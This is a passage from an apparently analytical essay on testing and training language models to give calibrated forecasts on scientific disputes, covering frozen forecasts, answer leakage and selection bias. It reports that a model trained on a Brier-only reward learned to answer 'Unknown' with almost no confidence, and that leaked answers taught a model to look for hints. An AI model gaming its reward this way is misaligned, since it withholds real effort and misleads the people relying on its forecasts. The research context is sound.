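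Recording forecasts now and scoring them later is slower but needs the fewest assumptions. Paleka and colleagues call waiting for live questions to resolve the gold standard. This method removes leakage, tests the models people actually consult, and keeps a record of every question, including those that stay open. Mao's 200 frozen questions about distant planets use this approach but don't include credences.

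Suppose a tester records a model's credences on 1,000 contested questions today, and 5 percent of those still open close each year. After five years about 226 will have closed, just short of the 246 needed for a margin of 5 points. After ten years about 40 percent will have closed, and if the model was right on 80 percent of those, the Manski bounds on its accuracy across all 1,000 are again 32 and 92 percent. Frozen forecasts are therefore also subject to selection, though they make it visible and let the tester compare questions that closed early with those that closed late. By then the model will be long out of use, so the result will be evidence about methods of eliciting confidence more than about any system then in use.

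### Training on the backtest

A developer with a good set of old questions will be tempted to train a model on it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did this with recent news. They used language models to turn about 248,000 articles into 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer them with a stated probability. On 302 questions from the following months, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times its size.

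The training also improved calibration on three benchmarks of facts and reasoning that contain no forecasts. This is some of the better evidence for transfer, because the model seems to have learned something general about when its confidence should be low. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models' confidence on maths problems and found that calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though it calls calibration on unfamiliar material a continuing challenge.

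Much depends on what the training rewards. If only right answers count, a confident error costs no more than a cautious one, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. Chandak and colleagues saw this happen. Rewarding the Brier score alone had a different fault. In their version, a model that states probability $q$ earns $2q - q^2$ if it is right and loses $q^2$ if it is wrong. If its best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

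$$2pq - q^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$ and then equals $p^2$. Honesty is the best policy, but on a hard question where $p$ is 0.1 the reward is only 0.01, hardly more than the zero for not trying. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. Adding a point for each right answer raised the expected reward to 0.11 and cut those answers to about 4 percent. A model trained on scientific disputes with the Brier score alone might learn the same evasion.

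Leaked answers do more damage in training than in testing. More than 40 percent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer in their text. Training on the uncorrected set made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. Removing the answers fixed this, but a current model also has the outcomes of old disputes in its weights, so training on those disputes would partly reward it for remembering how they ended.

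A vintage model avoids that difficulty but soon loses its advantage, because each dispute it trains on reveals something about what came next. Once it has learned how the disputes of 1900 ended, it no longer knows only what people knew in 1900. Paleka and colleagues describe this problem for news forecasts. Putting the questions in date order stops later answers from giving away earlier ones, but the model then practises only short-range forecasts.

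Training also teaches the model any bias in how the questions were selected. If dissenters are right in 70 percent of the training questions, a model with no other information gets its best Brier score by giving every dissenter a 0.70 probability of being right. Testing it on more questions from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, since they would share the bias. A model trained on one claim about drifting continents has effectively seen the others, so a developer would need to hold back whole disputes, and preferably all those from one era, taken from a list made at the time. There are perhaps a few hundred disputes available in all of science, and any used for training cannot be used for testing.
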